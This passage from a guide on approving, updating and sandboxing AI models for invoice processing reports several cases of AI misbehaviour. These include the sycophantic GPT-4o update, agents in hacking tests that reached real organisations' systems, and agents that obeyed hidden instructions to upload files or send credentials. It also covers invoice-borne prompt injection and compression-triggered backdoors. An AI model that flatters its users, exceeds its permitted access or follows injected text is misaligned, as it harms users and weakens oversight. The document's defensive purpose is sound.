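| Version pinning | An exact version under a fixed name, for how long, and the notice before the host withdraws it |
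| Audit rights | Access to audit reports, answers to follow-up questions, and permission to run automated tests |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. A promise not to train on invoices doesn't oblige the host to delete them, and many hosts keep requests for a while to look for abuse. Even if the host pins the weights, it may still be free to compress them or change the system prompt. The change notice should therefore explicitly cover the weights, their compression and the system prompt. It should also oblige the host to answer questions about a suspected change, since the hosts that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted gave no details.

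The company can monitor version pinning with the tests above, but it can't observe data deletion, data location or the use of subcontractors from outside. It should focus its negotiations on those terms and ask for an auditor's report on them. A small buyer usually has to accept standard terms, but it can still compare hosts and keep its most sensitive data out of its requests.

A breach of contract may also cost the host very little. Suppose a leak of supplier prices costs the company $500,000, and the contract limits the host's liability to one year's fees of $24,000. The company would recover less than 5% of its loss.

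### The right weights behind a different prompt

Suppose a reputable host serves exactly the weights the invoice company reviewed, and can prove it by attestation. The host later adds an instruction to keep answers brief and a filter that blocks requests about weapons. The model starts leaving out early-payment discounts, and the filter rejects invoices from a supplier of hunting equipment.

The host can fairly say that it serves the approved model, and findings about the weights remain valid, as they did when the accounts department reused the press-release model. But the company ran its trial invoices without the new instruction and filter, so the service is no longer the one it approved, even though every hash matches. This change calls for the same kind of review as an updated version, which the next section covers.

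Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe three separate incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X received a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Although a filter usually makes a model safer, the company needs to know that it exists, when it changes and what the application receives when it blocks something. The company doesn't need the filter's rules, which hosts have good reason to keep secret from attackers. The approval should name the whole service: the weights, compression, system prompt, filters and settings such as temperature. If the company ran its trials with a filter in place, a host that removes the filter has changed the approved service.

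## Updated versions of an approved model

An approval covers one version, but suppliers keep changing their models, so the invoice company needs a way to decide whether the model it runs today is the one its reviewers approved. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any finding about a model into two claims. The first is that a particular configuration gave a certain result when tested. The second is that people who later use the same name reach that configuration. If the second claim fails, the finding may still be true of some system, but nobody can tell which one.

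### When a model is still the one approved

To decide whether a model is still the one it approved, the company could compare its name, its weights, its measured behaviour or its whole configuration. The configuration includes the weights, their numerical precision, the chat template, the standing instructions, the filters and the settings. The table shows which of five common changes each comparison would reveal.

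| Change | Name | Weights | Measured behaviour | Whole configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model under its old name | No | Yes | If the tests cover what changed | Yes |
| The supplier fine-tunes it under its old name | No | Yes | If the tests cover what changed | Yes |
| A host compresses the weights to lower precision | No | Yes | Only if the effect is large enough | Yes |
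| Someone edits the chat template | No | No | If the tests cover what changed | Yes |
| A host redirects the name to a newer version | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |

A model's name is the least reliable way to tell whether it is still the approved version, partly because suppliers reuse names on purpose. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) distinguishes a stable snapshot from a moving alias, a name that gives users improved models without any change to their code. A host may also send requests to a different model during an outage, so one name can refer to two models within an hour.

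Comparing the weights of two versions won't reveal a changed template, and it is impossible when the model is closed and hosted. Measured behaviour is closer to what the company cares about, but two versions can get the same score while failing on different inputs, and a backdoor added in an update would leave the score unchanged.

Checking the whole configuration catches all five changes, along with many that don't matter. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind an answer. Even the four dated names, which buyers treat as fixed versions, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers from any name.

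If the company withdrew its approval at every new code, it would never have an approved model. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to serve as a reference, but the codes alone don't establish that. By their definition, a name is unstable only if its configurations differ materially, and they counted codes without testing whether the answers changed. A new code may reflect only a different processor. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers and has left the code out of its newer programming interface, so buyers are losing even this limited evidence of a change.

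The company can instead end an approval whenever the model's tools or any part of the configuration listed above changes, and then test the model's behaviour to decide whether to renew it. After other changes, such as new processors, a quick rerun of past invoices is enough unless the results look different.

An approval should also sometimes lapse even if the model hasn't changed. The company can set an expiry date, and it should review the model again when researchers publish a serious new attack. NCSC-NZ recommends repeating tests throughout a model's life because both models and testing methods change. If the company can no longer tell which version it is using, it has no basis for relying on the old findings.

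### How fine-tuning and compression can weaken safeguards

Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, and later modifications can undo some of that training. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) cites earlier research in which benign fine-tuning weakened a model's safety behaviour. The invoice company therefore has to repeat the attack tests if it fine-tunes its approved model, even on its own genuine invoices.

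Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest value the smaller format can hold introduces small errors, which can change the model's decisions. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a model refused to write a phishing template at 16 bits but wrote it at 4 bits, without any jailbreak.

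One example shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. The paper concludes that compression after training systematically degrades safeguards, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the wider findings mixed. In one study it cites, excessive compression made models more vulnerable, while moderate compression may have made them more resistant to jailbreaks. Another found that larger models behaved more consistently than small ones. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression can also strengthen refusals by accident, so a model may start rejecting legitimate inputs, such as an invoice for rat poison.

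A buyer therefore can't predict the effect of compression from the number of bits. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) notes that an attacker could exploit this, and cites an attack that leaves a model benign at full precision but malicious after compression. A company that tested the full-size files but deployed a compressed copy would have tested only the harmless version.

A company that compresses or fine-tunes a model to break up hidden malware, as NCSC-NZ suggests, should therefore test the resulting files. It should use its own trial invoices, because most of the research above measures refusals rather than obedience to hidden instructions. Much of that research also covers only English, and some of the company's suppliers may write in other languages.

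### Rules for new versions, and a register

The eight-country guidance calls for verifying and testing each new version before approving and using it, with no exception for small updates. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark similarly restricts deployment to models that have passed a formal approval process.

More detailed requirements come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements at three levels, from basic controls for every AI system to advanced ones for uses such as critical infrastructure. The current stable release, version 1.0, has a chapter on changes to models. A draft of that chapter from March 2026, *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, includes four requirements for hosted models:

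- **Level 1:** keep an inventory of hosted models, with the provider, address, model identifier and any fallback routes.
- **Level 2:** after the provider changes the model, version or routing, evaluate security again before continuing any high-risk use.
- **Level 2:** log the exact model identifier that the provider returns, or record that it returned none.
- **Level 3:** if the provider reveals too little about the model's identity or its changes, block the model or require explicit approval.

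Draft wording can change before release, and OWASP warns that requirement numbers may differ between versions. A buyer who wants one of these requirements in a contract should copy it from version 1.0 and cite that version.

The second requirement is narrower than NCSC-NZ's rule because it covers only high-risk uses. It also works only if the buyer learns about the change, so the company still needs tests for silent changes. Logging the identifier takes little effort, and after a wrong payment, investigators could use it to find out which version prepared the payment.

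The company also needs a register of approved versions. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes one that records each model's version, configuration and limits on use. In FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, the purpose of recording explicit versions is to bring provider changes to light instead of letting them be "silently absorbed". An entry for the invoice model might look like this:

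| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.1, with the hash of every file |
| Configuration | 8-bit weights, the supplier's template, the company's sixth set of instructions |
| Approved use | Preparing payments from emailed invoices, for a clerk to release |
| Access | Read-only queries to the supplier database |
| Evidence | The model's answer to every trial invoice and attack |
| Approval ends | On a change to any of the above, or on 30 June 2027 |
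| Fallback | Release 2.0, with its files and settings |

For a hosted model, the provider's identifier replaces the hashes.

FINOS also recommends requiring suppliers to publish detailed release notes and use clear version numbers, such as three-part numbers like 2.1.3. In ordinary software, a change in the last number conventionally means a fix that shouldn't disturb anything else. Model suppliers can number their versions the same way, but it is much harder for them to know whether a small change to training will have only a small effect.

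### What past updates contained

In its article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, studied 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm through a model's reach and the many systems that depend on it. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

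The first figure is easy to overinterpret because it covers updates that could increase risk through new features, greater capability or wider availability, such as the launch of an iPhone app. That launch may matter to a regulator but make no difference to the invoice company. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the study presumably counted something other than whole changelogs. The study is also dated, and it could cover only the changes that suppliers chose to announce.

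The Future Society proposes full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and lighter checks or none for minor improvements. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it relies on someone correctly judging which updates are minor. OpenAI expected an April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, but had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

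OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

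OpenAI's usual tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had therefore used three configurations under one name: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a changed system prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier couldn't know whether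 their findings still applied.

This is OpenAI's own account, but it includes admissions that a company would have little reason to invent. Buyers can learn more from the failure of the tests than from the sycophancy. Repeating last year's tests reveals only the kinds of change that last year's testers expected. If a clerk at the invoice company asks the model, "This amount is right, isn't it?", a more agreeable version may say yes too readily, and a test that contains only invoices would never reveal this. The company should let a few experienced clerks use the new version for a day and take their complaints seriously, even if they can't quantify them.

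### One thousand attacks on two versions

Even where the tests do cover a change, an overall score can conceal it. Suppose the company runs the same 1,000 attacks against the old and new versions of its model. The old version fails on 50 and the new one on 45, so the supplier could truthfully advertise 10% fewer failures. But only 15 of the failures are the same:

| | New version resists | New version fails |
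|---|---|---|
| **Old version resists** | 920 | 30 |
| **Old version fails** | 35 | 15 |

After the update, 35 attacks that used to work failed, and 30 that used to fail worked. If reviewers compare only the total number of successful attacks, they will see a drop of five and miss that 65 results changed.

The improvement may be luck. If the update made no overall difference, each of the 65 changed results would be equally likely to be better or worse, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 30 would occur about 62% of the time.

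The new failures may also be more harmful than the old ones. Suppose the 35 attacks that no longer work had diverted payments, while the 30 that now work leak suppliers' prices. If the clerk still catches nine in ten diversions but no leaks, the update would prevent only three or four successful diversions and allow 30 leaks.

Some of the 30 attacks may have succeeded by chance. To estimate how many, the company can repeat the whole test on the old version. If ten attacks that failed the first time now succeed, roughly ten of the 30 may be due to chance. The company can then repeat each of the 30 attacks 20 times on both versions. If an attack never works on the old version but works 14 times on the new one, the update has almost certainly made the model more vulnerable to it.

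This comparison requires the old version's answers to every attack. The company should save them when it first approves a model, because a host may have withdrawn the old version by the time of the comparison. NCSC-NZ adds that a comparison is invalid if someone has compromised the reference data, so the company should store the answers where neither the supplier nor the model can alter them.

The company also needs some attacks tailored to the new model, since testers may have developed the old ones against its predecessor. Before it sees the results, it should decide which new failures it will accept. If it accepts none, it may never install another update. A more workable limit is to accept a new failure only if the application's other safeguards prevent it from causing a wrong payment or a leak.

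### What a change review covers

A change review of a new version concentrates on what changed and what the change could affect. The reviewers compare the files' hashes, read the supplier's notes and decide for each earlier finding whether the change could have made it false.

| Change | Findings the company can reuse | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| New processors or serving software | Findings about the model's files and supplier | A check for known flaws in the software, and a sample of past invoices |
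| New chat template | File checks on the weights, if their hash is unchanged | Template check and all behaviour tests |
| Compression by the company | Origin of the original files, and supplier checks | File checks and all behaviour tests on the compressed copy |
| Fine-tuning by the supplier | Supplier checks, and checks on files whose hashes match | Signature, remaining file checks, backdoor search and behaviour tests |
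| Retraining, or a name redirected to a newer model | Recent supplier checks, and the threat model as a starting point | Everything else, in a full review |

Most of these changes require new behaviour tests, so the reviewer saves work mainly by reusing the supplier checks and the threat model. A program can run most of the behaviour tests. For compressed models, the draft OWASP chapter requires the organisation to repeat the same safety tests on the compressed copy and keep the results as a separate record tied to that copy's version or hash.

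Several things should lead to a full review even if the update looks small:

- The supplier or host has changed hands.
- The company wants to give the model new data, new users or new permissions.
- Nobody can find out what changed.
- The change review finds a serious new failure that nobody can explain.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company accepts any update that raises the share of misread invoices by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Five updates that each raise it by the full 0.1 points would take the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, or from 100 misread invoices a month to 200. The reviewers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full review.

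The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a related approach to models derived from ones that their developers have already assessed. The Future Society would extend this to updates, so that an update wouldn't require a new assessment from scratch if it neither increases capabilities nor weakens safety features. This exemption can reduce paperwork, but someone still has to test the new version to know whether its safety features are weaker.

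### Agreeing changes in advance

US medical device regulation offers a way to make some of these decisions early. Manufacturers often want to improve a device's AI software after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it, but a significant change normally requires a new application. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes still require a new application.

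The invoice company could write a similar plan for compressing its model from 16 to 8 bits. The plan might require that the compressed version misread no more than 0.5% of the amounts on 5,000 past invoices and that no new attacks cause a wrong payment. The model's permissions would have to stay the same. If the compressed version met these conditions, an engineer could install it without another meeting.

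The comparison fits less well when a supplier makes the changes. A device manufacturer controls its own changes and can describe them beforehand, while the invoice company learns about a new release when the supplier announces it, so it can agree on the tests in advance but not on the change. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer, whereas a team inside the company might be tempted to set limits that its favourite model will meet, so someone outside that team should approve the plan.

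### Security fixes that can't wait

Reviews can also do harm by delaying urgent fixes. Suppose a newly published attack works six times in ten on the company's current model, and all 100 hostile invoices a month use it. Of the 60 successes, 48 divert payments and 12 leak prices. The clerk stops nine in ten diversions, which leaves an average of 4.8 diversions and 12 leaks. At $5,000 each, these cost $84,000 a month, or $2,800 a day. If the supplier has a fixed version ready, a ten-day review costs the company $28,000.

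The delay can be much shorter than that. Running 1,000 attacks at ten seconds each takes less than three hours on one machine. Meetings and supplier questionnaires usually take longer, but they can wait a week if the company has already examined the supplier.

An emergency approval can therefore cover a few days while the rest of the review is completed. The company should name in advance who may grant one, and the approval should expire automatically. The draft OWASP chapter includes a strict requirement, at level 3, to block any model that fails its tests unless someone designated in advance overrides the block and documents the business reason.

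The company may also be able to reduce the danger before it changes the model. Fixed wording for messages to payees would stop the leaks, which account for $2,000 of the $2,800 a day. Many security fixes change the software that loads the model but not the weights or template, so the company should install those quickly, with a short test on past invoices.

A staged release limits the harm from a bad update by giving it only some of the work at first. If the new version handles 5% of invoices, it receives about 33 a day. A version that misreads one invoice in ten would have about a 97% chance of misreading at least one on the first day (1 − 0.9^33). But a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% would mean about ten misread invoices a month instead of five, which is hard to tell from random variation. OpenAI had also tried its update on a small group of users first, but the ratings it collected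 didn't show that anything was wrong. A staged release reveals a problem only if the company measures what got worse, and even then a backdoor can stay inactive throughout.

The company also needs to be able to return quickly to the old version. The draft standard calls for automatic rollback when error rates, delays or alerts pass agreed limits. It requires the rollback to restore the weights, configuration and other dependencies together, because old weights with a new template would be an untested combination. Rolling back can't recover a payment already sent, and it may bring back the weakness the update was meant to fix.

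### Retirement dates and the workload

A buyer can skip many optional updates, but hosts eventually withdraw old versions. Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to a directory by Gupta (2026). Kovrr also gives 60 days as the shortest notice for some production services. It says preview models may disappear with a few weeks' notice, and puts the typical life of a model at 12 to 18 months. Kovrr sells software for measuring cyber risk and profits from concern about such risks, so buyers should check these figures against their own contracts. Notice may also differ between services from the same provider.

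Sixty days' notice gives the company about 43 working days to replace a model. If a full review takes 15, the company has 28 left to choose a replacement, adapt its software and release the new version in stages. If the first candidate fails the review, there may be barely enough time to review another. For an important application, the company should review a fallback model before it receives notice.

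Updates add to the review work. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. Suppose the company uses four hosted models and, each year, replaces each one once and receives five updates to each. Giving all 4 replacements and 20 updates a full review of 15 working days would take 360 working days a year. If the updates got two-day change reviews instead, and only the replacements got full reviews, the total would be 100 days.

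That is still a lot for a small company. It can save more by using fewer models, pinning versions and combining several optional updates into one review. Running open-weight models on its own servers also removes the retirement deadline, since no supplier can withdraw files the company has already downloaded. But the supplier may stop fixing an old model, and the company would then have to choose between accepting a known weakness and doing a new review.

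## Isolation during the review and access limits after it

Reviewers have to run a new version before anyone has approved it, and they attack it while it runs. If it contains harmful code or follows hidden instructions, the damage may well start during the tests. The invoice company should therefore test every candidate where it can't reach anything valuable, and keep some of those restrictions in daily use.

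### Building a sealed test environment

Isolation has five parts:

1. The candidate runs on a machine, or in a cloud account, that shares no network, storage or logins with the company's real systems.
2. The machine holds no production credentials, the passwords and keys that open those systems.
3. The supplier database holds only invented records, and a dummy bank records payments instead of making them.
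4. A firewall blocks all outbound connections, so the reviewers copy in the files and software beforehand.
5. Someone checks before each round of tests that the blocks work.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which describes how the company restricts its own agents, gives the reason for the second part. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no user, attacker or model can steal it from there.

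The accuracy tests need past invoices, which contain real names and prices. The company can replace those details before it copies the invoices into the isolated review environment, as long as it changes the correct answers to match.

For a hosted model, the firewall has to allow one connection, to the host. A small relay program outside the test environment can hold the company's API key and add it to each request. The relay should reject requests with any other key, because data can leak even through an approved address. Anthropic describes a case in which its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. A file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there.

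A short program inside the environment can check the blocks by trying to connect to an outside website, the real supplier database and the company's mail server. Every attempt must fail. The program should also contact the dummy bank, which must answer. Otherwise, the other attempts may have failed only because the program had no working network connection.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted on real systems during tests by two organisations with far more security expertise than the invoice company. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking hacking tests in an outside partner's environment and had been told they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the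 partner, the models did have internet access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Six runs were involved, and the earliest incident dated back to April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating the connections beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner.

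The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools. It found no resulting harm, but in several cases harm was avoided only because the people targeted were vigilant. The activity began on 25 July, and no system monitored the tests themselves as they ran. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

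These counts are weak evidence of how often an invoice model would misbehave, because the agents had been told to solve hacking challenges, the suppliers' usual filters were off, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The causes are more relevant to a buyer. Anthropic and its partner relied on a block that didn't exist, and UK AISI was too slow to revisit an old decision about internet access as models became more capable.

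In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it was describing both kinds of failure. A buyer doesn't have to decide how much each contributed, because a working block would have kept the models off the internet either way.

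Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for partners who test its models with reduced safeguards. These practices include no internet access by default, keys kept outside the environment, a check before every evaluation, and live monitoring that can stop a run. Two less obvious practices would also suit the invoice company. Limits should be given as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, because descriptions may turn out to be false. Every task should also be solvable, because an agent that can't finish by the permitted route often looks for another. If a trial invoice has no matching order in the test database, the model should be able to refer it to a clerk.

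### One invoice through the approved system

After approval, the model needs real invoices and supplier records, so the company can no longer isolate it completely. It can still block the model's access to the bank. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) notes that the application can refuse the model's requests, so the company should enforce access limits between the request and the action.

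Suppose an invoice for $430 appears to come from a stationery supplier but contains hidden instructions for the model to pay $18,000 into a new account. The employee who starts the day's batch of invoices is allowed to approve stationery purchases up to $2,000.

1. The application opens a session for this invoice. It gives the model's server a token, a temporary credential that lasts five minutes and allows it to read this supplier's record and propose one payment.
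2. The model obeys the hidden text and proposes $18,000 to the new account.
3. Ordinary software checks the form of the proposal. It accepts a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and discards everything else, including the new account number.
4. The enforcement point compares the amount with the order and with the employee's limit. It fits neither, so the enforcement point blocks the payment and sends the invoice to a clerk with the reason.

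If the model had proposed $430, the enforcement point would have taken the account number from the supplier database and checked that the invoice was unpaid. It would then have passed the payment to a separate service, the only part of the system with bank credentials.

The third step treats the model's output as untrusted data, so the software should never run it as a command or paste it into a database query. The software should show the model's comments to the clerk as plain text, so that a link in them can't load anything. These checks concern only form. A well-formed proposal can still be false, so the fourth step has to compare it with records that the model can't change.

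The model's server should have its own identity instead of using the employee's login. The enforcement point then allows only actions that both the server and the employee are permitted to take, and the log records which one took each action. If something goes wrong, the company can cut off the model's access without affecting the employee's. Anthropic uses this arrangement in Cowork, where the user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine and each session has a limited token that can be revoked separately.

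Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them and wants organisations to withdraw elevated access once a task is complete, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A token stolen from the invoice system would open one supplier's record for at most five minutes, whereas a stolen database password might open all the records until somebody changed it.

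### Noticing trouble and stopping it

For each invoice, the log should contain the text the model received, the model's version, its database queries, its proposal, the enforcement point's decision and the name of anyone who approved the payment. Investigators will need the text because, as Anthropic points out, after a poisoned document has misdirected an agent, a log of actions shows only a successful, authorised request. The company should store the log where the model's server can't alter it, and restrict who can read it, since it contains prices and bank details.

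Isolation can make monitoring harder. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic let administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. The invoice company can avoid much of this problem by monitoring the enforcement point, because every payment passes through it.

A sudden rise in blocked proposals is a useful warning. If the enforcement point normally blocks five a day and has blocked 20 by 10 a.m., either someone is attacking the system or part of it has broken. The company can stop unattended payments automatically when the count reaches 20 and find the cause afterwards.

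Successful attacks don't show up among the blocked proposals, so a clerk should also check a random sample of released payments. Checking 1% of 20,000 monthly payments takes a little over three hours at one minute each. This would catch a single diverted payment only about one time in 100, so it mainly helps to show when misreadings have become more common.

When an alarm proves serious, the company should first hold all unsent payments and then revoke the model's access by cancelling its tokens. If the payment service sends each day's payments together at five in the afternoon, an alarm at three can still stop them. The company can then roll back to the fallback version in its register, or return to manual processing if the same attack works on both versions. It should rehearse these steps on a quiet day, because a rehearsal can reveal problems such as the payment service still accepting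 cancelled tokens.

### What a payment cap is worth

The company could let payments up to a set cap go out without a clerk. To isolate the effect of the cap, suppose that the account lookup and the comparison with orders have both failed. All 100 hostile invoices in a month try to divert a payment, and 300 trials without a successful diversion have put the upper bound on their success rate at 1%. At that rate, an average of one succeeds each month, so the company can lose up to $20,000 a month on average with a $20,000 cap and up to $500 with a $500 cap.

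To get the same $500 bound by testing alone, the company would have to show that the success rate is 40 times lower, or 0.025%:

100 × 0.00025 × $20,000 = $500

That would take about 3 ÷ 0.00025 = 12,000 clean trials instead of 300, and the attacks would have to differ enough to count as independent. The cap also limits losses from attacks the trials didn't cover, so the table also includes a month of adapted attacks that succeed 80% of the time.

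| Cap on unattended payments | Largest average loss at 1% | Largest average loss at 80% | Clean trials for a $500 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $1.6 million | 12,000 |
| $500 | $500 | $40,000 | 300 |

The 40-fold reduction applies only to payments that nobody checks. If the attackers keep requesting $20,000, the one successful request a month goes to the clerk, who misses one in ten. The expected loss is then $2,000 a month, a tenfold reduction.

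Attackers can also send more invoices. With a $500 cap and a 1% success rate, 4,000 hostile invoices a month would bring the loss back to $20,000. The company therefore needs a daily limit on the total paid without human approval, and a lower limit for accounts it has never paid before.

If 30% of the 20,000 monthly invoices are for more than $500, the clerk still has to check 6,000 a month under the cap. That takes 100 hours and costs $4,000, compared with $13,300 for checking all 20,000.

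### Separating untrusted text from decisions

A cap limits the damage after a hidden instruction has worked. The application's design can also prevent the instruction from determining which action the agent takes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action.

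One of their examples is an agent that searches for this month's invoices and emails the information to the accounting department. In a naive design, instructions in a malicious file could make the agent read other files and email them to an attacker. In a safer design, a separate model checks whether each file contains an invoice and can answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most cause a wrong yes.

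CaMeL, a more general design, also divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the program can pass on but the first model never reads. A hidden instruction may therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program.

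*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, an enforcement point that checks every action an agent attempts against written rules. The researchers tried two sets of rules. Under the strict set, FORGE refuses consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. Under the more flexible set, it checks whether the user requested each action and where the action's details came from.

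Both designs make attacks much rarer, but agents also complete fewer tasks:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 percentage points, on a different benchmark |
| FORGE, strict rules | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| FORGE, flexible rules | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |

The first row comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of agents that delegate work to one another. The two strongest models lost only 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve. One of them, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adapted attacks might still succeed. The FORGE figures come from GPT-4o, a much older model, whose average run rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 under the flexible rules and 10.2 under the strict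 ones.

CaMeL can also add rules about where data may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested these extra checks on simulated banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67–71% of the tasks without the checks, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them. There were only 16 different tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large.

Ordinary business rules seem to have much smaller drawbacks. When FORGE enforced an airline's rules on simulated customer-service agents, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. With a shop's rules, it rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. Average running time changed by less than 7% in both cases. Most of the gains came from tasks in which FORGE blocked an action and the agent could then correct its mistake. The invoice company's rule against paying more than the order amount is an ordinary business rule, so the company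 should start with rules like that one.

Separation can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL involved such a handoff. One agent had put untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. A modified design that sends instructions and data separately stopped all the attacks in the test but lowered task success by another 3.2 points.

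False data is harder to stop than false instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted false data still succeeded about a quarter of the time against CaMeL. Garby and colleagues' design let attacks through in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had replaced the document.

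An invoice is also a request for payment, so separating instructions from data cannot reveal that it is false. The company still needs to compare invoices with orders.

### What access limits leave open

Some harm can occur within the access limits. If a dishonest supplier bills the company $480 for paper it never delivered, the bill will pass every check in the system as long as it matches an open order. The company still needs someone to confirm the delivery, as it did before it used AI.

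A model's output can also lead a person to do what the model isn't allowed to do, as with the insurer's false summary. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model write to the clerk, "The supplier has confirmed the higher price, please release today." The clerk has the right to release the payment, so the enforcement point allows it. The company can reduce this risk by showing the clerk the invoice, the order and the reason for the block, without the model's advice.

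Approvals are also less useful when people give them without paying attention. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the company says users paid less attention as they saw more requests. It then restricted what the agent could reach and let it work freely inside those limits, which cut the number of requests by 84%. The invoice company's cap is a similar limit, but 6,000 payments a month is still nearly 300 each working day. Automatically comparing amounts with orders would let the clerk concentrate on the payments that don't match.

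A person can also start the attack without knowing it. In an exercise at Anthropic, a tester persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send out the employee's credentials. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee for approval would have been a weak defence, because the employee had entered the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the attack.

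Each limit also makes the model less useful, and at some point another tool may do the job better. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. It also recommends introducing agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. If half of the company's suppliers can send invoices in a fixed electronic format, an ordinary program can read those invoices without following any instructions hidden in them. The company would then need the model only for the other half.

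## The whole review, from request to decision

The invoice company now has its checks and access limits. It still has to put them in order, decide which results would stop the review, and name someone responsible for each step.

| Step | Question | Acceptable evidence | What stops the review | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the use and access | What will the model do, with which data and permissions? | A written request for one version and one use | Nobody will answer for the results | Department that wants the model |
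| Build the threat model | What could go wrong, and at what cost? | A data flow diagram and ranked threats | A loss the company couldn't survive and can't limit | Security team, with the department |
| Establish origin | Who released these files? | A valid signature from the expected identity, or hashes confirmed through another channel | A failed signature that nobody can explain | Security team |
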